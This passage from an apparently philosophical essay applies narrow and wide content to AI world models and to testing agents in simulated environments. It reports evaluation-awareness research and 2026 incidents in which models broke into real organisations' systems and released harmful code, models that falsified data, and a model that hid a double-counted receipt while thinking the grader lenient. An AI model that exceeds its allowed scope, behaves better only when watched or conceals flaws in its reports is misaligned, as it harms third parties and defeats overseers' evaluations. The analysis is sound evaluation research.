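where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Its predictions were poor. The researchers then used software that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. In one sample of solar systems the best formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't even mention distance, and each of four other samples gave a different formula. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

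In a related test on Othello, they trained models further on small invented tasks whose answers depended only on the board, and checked whether the models gave the same answer for different games that led to the same board. A language model already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703, while one trained on no games scored 0.708. The trained models tended to group boards by which moves were legal next. The taxi model stored its intersections in a similar way but still distinguished them, so this tendency doesn't show that a model lacks a map.

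In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with orbits partly to the way the first model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the model started with no information about which bins were close together. Its learned map of space was still imprecise after training. Liu and colleagues gave new models ordinary numerical coordinates, in a simpler simulation with one planet, and varied how many past positions each model could use.

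When the model was given 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only two, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The model with the longer history made better predictions.

An ellipse and a force both correctly describe such an orbit, so neither model has to represent anything falsely. We would expect their predictions to differ if something knocked the planet off course. A model that fits one ellipse to the whole history should go wrong, while one that computes the force from the last two positions should soon recover. Liu and colleagues only speculate about such cases. Their evidence comes from probes, so it doesn't show that the models use these quantities as the taxi model uses its map.

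### Three descriptions of one failure

A believer in wide content might have said of the original taxi result that the model had a false map of Manhattan. If the map includes a nonexistent street, the model should tend to make the same mistake on every route through that corner, and correcting that part of the map should fix all those routes. These predictions did badly for the random-walk model. Its record of legal turns was nearly perfect, and its mistakes depended mostly on how the trip had gone so far. A better description in the same terms is that the model has a true map but sometimes misrepresents where the taxi is. If so, correcting the represented position should make illegal turns rarer, as Beckmann and colleagues found.

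A solipsist describes which of the model's internal states follow which, and which turns each state promotes. From this transition structure, he can predict the next turn after any route or any change to the activations. He can also explain how a weak signal allows an overlapping direction to take over. But he needs a street map to tell whether the turn is illegal or whether the transition structure differs from the true one.

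Someone can also examine a single wrong answer by combining the model's internal states with plain facts about the world. The strongest direction in the model's internal state is the one that usually occurs at 5th and 42nd, but the taxi's moves have taken it to another corner, and no street leads west from there. As in the case of the router and the bridge, they can describe this mismatch without saying that any state is about a corner. They can also predict that strengthening the direction that usually occurs at the taxi's actual corner will help.

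So the experiments support adding facts about the world to the internal story when we want to predict outcomes, but they don't favor explaining errors by content over explaining them by a mismatch between the model's states and the world, described without content. A defender of content can still point to a pattern across five taxi models of different sizes and training. The models whose activations reliably identified the taxi's position also handled detours far better. This pattern holds even though the models use different activations, and "it correctly represents where it is" is a natural way to state it. But the researchers measured this by matching activations to intersections, so "its states match the taxi's position" applies to the same five models and yields the same predictions.

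A street closure would distinguish the two descriptions more clearly. Suppose Manhattan closes a street that the model's map shows as open, while the matching street stays open in an otherwise identical city on Twin Earth. If the training history makes the map about Manhattan, the map is now false. But a driver who uses a copy of the model in the twin city will get home without trouble. To predict that, we need to know what the model will print and which streets are open where the driver is, but not which city the map is about.

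## Testing agents in simulated surroundings

An agent, a model that acts through tool calls, might delete the only copy of a company's accounts if it were tested on the real server. Developers therefore often build a mock server with invented files and record what the agent does there. They assume it would do the same on a real server. This assumption is a form of methodological solipsism, because it treats the model's behavior as depending only on its internal states and inputs. If that is right, an environment that supplies the same inputs can stand in for the real one, just as Winograd's program ran equally well on blocks that didn't exist.

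### What a simulation has to match

For a single reply, the assumption follows from the screening-off argument. An agent's task takes many steps, however, and the surroundings respond at each of them. Write hₜ for everything in the context before step t, xₜ for what the model then produces, and rₜ for the reply it gets back. The probability of a whole run is the product, over all the steps, of

p(xₜ | hₜ, θ) × e(rₜ | hₜ, xₜ),

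where e is the probability that the environment gives that reply. The first factor depends only on the model and its context, and the second on the surroundings. If the mock server has the same e as the real one for every history the model could reach, every kind of behavior will be exactly as common in the test as on the real server.

That condition is demanding. A model that wants to free disk space might check a backup's date, compare two folders or write to the office manager. The mock server has to answer each request as the real one would, including requests that its builders never thought of. Small mismatches also add up. Suppose the mock replies are so good that at any step, whatever has happened so far, they could differ from the real ones at most 2 percent of the time. Over 20 steps, the chance that every reply matches could still be as low as

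0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

In the worst case, the rate at which the model loses important files could differ by 33 percentage points between the test and the real server. A model that ignored the mismatches would behave the same in both.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. It does not refute the solipsist assumption. If the inputs in testing and real use matched, a model could do no better than guess which it was in. A model that does better has detected a difference in the inputs, so the tester was wrong to believe that they matched.

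### Telling tests from real use

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to classify them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

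Li and colleagues ran a newer version with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. After each transcript, they asked a model up to five questions, such as whether the exchange probably came from a benchmark or from a live product, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that indicated a test. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. They also found a confounder, which was the model that had written the transcript. Among real-use transcripts, it accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in scores, and every judge rated one Claude model's transcripts the most lifelike. A model's writing style can therefore make real use look more or less like a test.

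Test tasks also differ from the tasks that users usually bring to a chatbot, which rarely include multiple-choice physics exams. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between a model's awareness of being tested that comes from the task and awareness that comes from the environment. Awareness that comes from the task may be unavoidable, because many of the dangers that testers worry about arise only in high-stakes work that probably nobody gives to models yet. A model given such work could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the mock server is.

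A fairer test of the environment pairs real data with an imitation of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes such a test by the institute. When asked to tell real usage data from synthetic copies, Opus 5 was right 95 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Opus 4.7, an older model, was right 72 percent of the time.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. In the institute's main test, Opus 5 raised the possibility in only 9.8 percent of runs. The institute attributed this low rate to its new methods for making environments realistic, but warned that models may be able to act on an awareness of being tested without writing it down.

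Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluated GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of Apollo's samples, and in 50.6 percent when the model reasoned at maximum length. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence either way about its alignment, partly because Astra so often showed awareness of being tested.

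OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by starting from real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to models, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, and had Astra write a new last turn. Another model simulated the replies to Astra's tool calls, and could run code in a reconstructed workspace to do so. The inputs therefore stay close to the real ones until the first simulated reply. A judge shown the original and simulated turns side by side picked the simulated one as real 42.6 percent of the time, not far below the 50 percent expected for a perfect imitation. Some of the gap may come from style, since a mixture of models wrote the originals.

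Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and Sol received 73. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model had written about being tested, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags than Sol. Suspicion of a test is therefore less likely to explain Astra's lower count, but the check can't detect suspicions the models didn't write down.

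### Changing the signal inside the model

Researchers can look for such unwritten suspicions in the activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, applied to six models with public weights. The researchers find a direction that distinguishes test contexts from ordinary conversations, then push the activations along or against it, as Marks and Tegmark did with truth. If the signal affects behavior, pushing along the direction should make the model act more as it does in tests, and pushing against it should have the opposite effect.

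*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that probes could easily distinguish tests from real use, but that adding the probe direction to activations at a single layer hardly changed the behavior of three models. The study suggests that a stronger intervention across several layers is needed.

Anthropic has weakened the signal in its own models. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's review of that model's system card, quotes the company's report that this made the model modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions but had little effect on most other behavior. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern.

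Anthropic considered two explanations. The model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested, in which case it would cooperate with misuse more often in real use than the tests suggest. Or the signal may be part of how the model recognizes attempts at misuse. It would then also appear when a real user tried something harmful, and the test results would apply to real use.

If the second explanation is right, "this is a test" is a bad name for the signal, which means something closer to "someone is trying to get me to do harm." Researchers could compare the two explanations by measuring the signal during real attempts at misuse, but they couldn't determine from the activations alone which attempts were real.

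Anthropic's card for Opus 5 describes a more detailed way of reading activations, in which a network translates them into short English descriptions. In one task, an early version of the model was auditing expenses under instructions that didn't mention grading. Two rules applied to one receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. The model wrote that it would include both and point out the overlap. At that moment, the translated activations included "maybe the grader is lenient." The final report counted the receipt twice and didn't mention the overlap.

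### Can "this is a test" be narrow?

The word "grader" comes from the translating network, and researchers have to decide how far to trust it. Suppose the model did represent its work as something a grader would check. An identical copy with the same context, auditing a real company's expenses, would have the same activations and produce the same double-counted total. We could say that both copies represent that someone will grade their work, which is true only for the copy being tested.

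"This is a test" is like "I'm ill" in Fodor's example of Sam and Misha, because each copy's "this" refers to its own task. The two copies can therefore share a narrow content although one is right and the other wrong. Narrow content is easier to find here than for "water" or "Newcastle," because "someone will grade this work" doesn't have to name anything in particular.

However, "this is a test" could describe several different states. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind some benchmark tasks, and it nearly always answered that someone wanted practical work done. When they asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it classified them as tests more than 89 percent of the time. A model could also represent that its actions have no consequences, which is different from representing who wrote the task. A probe trained on tests and real conversations could detect any of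 these states.

Whether the state is true makes no difference to the model's next output, given the state and the context. It does matter to the tester, though in a surprising way. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of tasks when its "test" state is on and in 20 percent when it is off. If the state is on in 80 percent of tests but only 10 percent of real tasks, the tester measures a rate of

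0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.048,

while the rate in real use is

0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.181.

The test makes the model look almost four times as safe as it is. Suppose instead that the state is also on in 80 percent of real tasks. The state is then false in most real tasks, but the model misbehaves in 4.8 percent of tasks in both settings, so the test result is accurate.

The success argument explains an agent's success by the truth of its states. In simulated tests, however, a state that is usually true makes the test an unreliable estimate of behavior in real use, while a state that is on equally often in tests and real use does not. To correct the estimate, the tester needs to know how often the state is on in each setting, and how the model behaves when the state is on and when it is off. None of these figures depends on what the state means, as long as the tester can identify it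 in both settings.

### The misconfigured evaluations of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into a real company's systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models reached the internet and gained access to the systems of three real organizations.

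In each run, the model's exercise was to find a piece of information hidden on another machine. According to the instructions, the environment was a simulation and the model had no internet access. The model did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environments. Neither company knew that the model had this access.

The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what they took their surroundings to be:

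| Model | Runs | What it took the target to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Eventually real; in two runs, a real company that must be part of the exercise | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Part of a simulation, after considering that the internet might be real | Continued |
| An internal research model | 1 | Simulated for most of the run, then real | Stopped |

Mythos 5 wrote early on that a certain step would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that the internet wasn't real. It didn't recognize the genuine authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the scene. It released harmful code that ran on 15 real systems. When automated scanners began to install the code, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters.

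Anthropic says that the models acted under "the false belief that all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope." It also says that in most cases they were wrong about whether the environment was real. These mistakes are different, because a model can know that a company is real and still think the exercise permits it to break in, as Opus 4.7 did in two runs. Anthropic says that whenever a model recognized a real system and continued, it was because it assumed this was part of the challenge. But its detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the four Opus runs, so it is unclear what the model believed about its target in the other two. Anthropic relied on what the models wrote and reported no measurements of their activations in these runs.

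All three models were right that they were in a test. High evaluation awareness would not have prevented the harm and might have made it more likely, since the models could assume that whatever they found was part of the exercise. A tester who measures only whether a model represents "this is a test" will not learn whether it also represents "nothing here is real."

More realistic simulations could make a model more likely to mistake a live system for a test. If a test environment supplies exactly the inputs that a live system would, the model can't tell which one it is in. Anthropic notes that such exercises commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence that the target is real. A model trained on many lifelike simulations might reasonably conclude that the next lifelike system it encounters is probably also a simulation.

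### One run in a sandbox and one on a live system

Suppose two copies of a model receive the same instructions for an exercise, which say they have no internet access. One copy's commands go to a sandbox, a sealed environment with invented machines. The other copy's commands go to a real clinic's server because of a misconfiguration, and for the first ten steps the server happens to return the same text as the sandbox. If the software also uses the same random numbers, the two copies issue the same ten commands. The tenth command exposes a file of invented patients in the sandbox and a file of real patients at the clinic.

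The command has the same explanation in both runs. The weights and the context produced a state that we can call "simulated," and in that state the model issued the command. To explain the harm, we have to add that the second copy's commands reached a real clinic.

The description "It mistook a real system for a simulated one" is true only of the copy connected to the clinic. It can't explain the command, since the copy in the sandbox issued the same command and wasn't mistaken. The description does identify the run that did harm, but only because it includes the fact that the system was real.

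A model can mistake a real system for a simulated one in only one way, by being in the "simulated" state while connected to a live system. The mistake is therefore a conjunction of an inner condition and an outer one, and combining the inside of one such run with the outside of another produces the same mistake. Truth didn't divide this neatly in the case of the router and the bridge, because the router's state could be true in two ways. Once we have settled which state counts as "simulated," the mistake can't explain more than the model's state and surroundings do.

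When people blame the harm on the mistake, they usually also mean that the model would have stopped if it had known its target was real. That would be useful to know, but it is a claim about the state's internal role, and it isn't true of every model. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Opus 4.7 reached the same conclusion in four runs and didn't stop in any of them, so that mistake can't explain what it did afterward. Mythos 5's remark that the step would not be okay on the real internet suggests that it would have stopped, but it never returned to the question. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from these three incidents, which were not a controlled comparison.

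A defender of wide content can reply that the single word "mistook" covers different models, targets and misleading clues, and that it points to the remedy of telling the model the truth. Anthropic agrees that accurate instructions might have helped. But the UK institute's experiments with Astra suggest that the output depends on the instructions, whether or not the system is real. The institute simulated difficult exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, though there was no real internet. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

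Astra often considered that these environments might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. The institute said that if Astra attacks only when it correctly reasons that a target is simulated, the results are much weaker evidence about what it would do to real targets. If Astra's "simulated" state comes on only when an environment has telltale flaws, it should stay off on a live system. But if it also comes on when a live system merely looks odd, as it did for Mythos 5, Astra could mistake that system for a simulation and attack it. The institute has to find out what turns the state on and which of those triggers occur on live systems.

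Wide content therefore doesn't distinguish a model that wrongly believes its target isn't real from one that knows it is real and doesn't care. On a live server, both could issue the same commands and do the same damage, but they differ internally. To find out which one she has, a developer can give the model strong evidence that its target is real and see whether it stops. She can hardly do this on a real clinic's server, so she has to use a sandbox, and the result is informative only if the model believes the sandbox is a live system.
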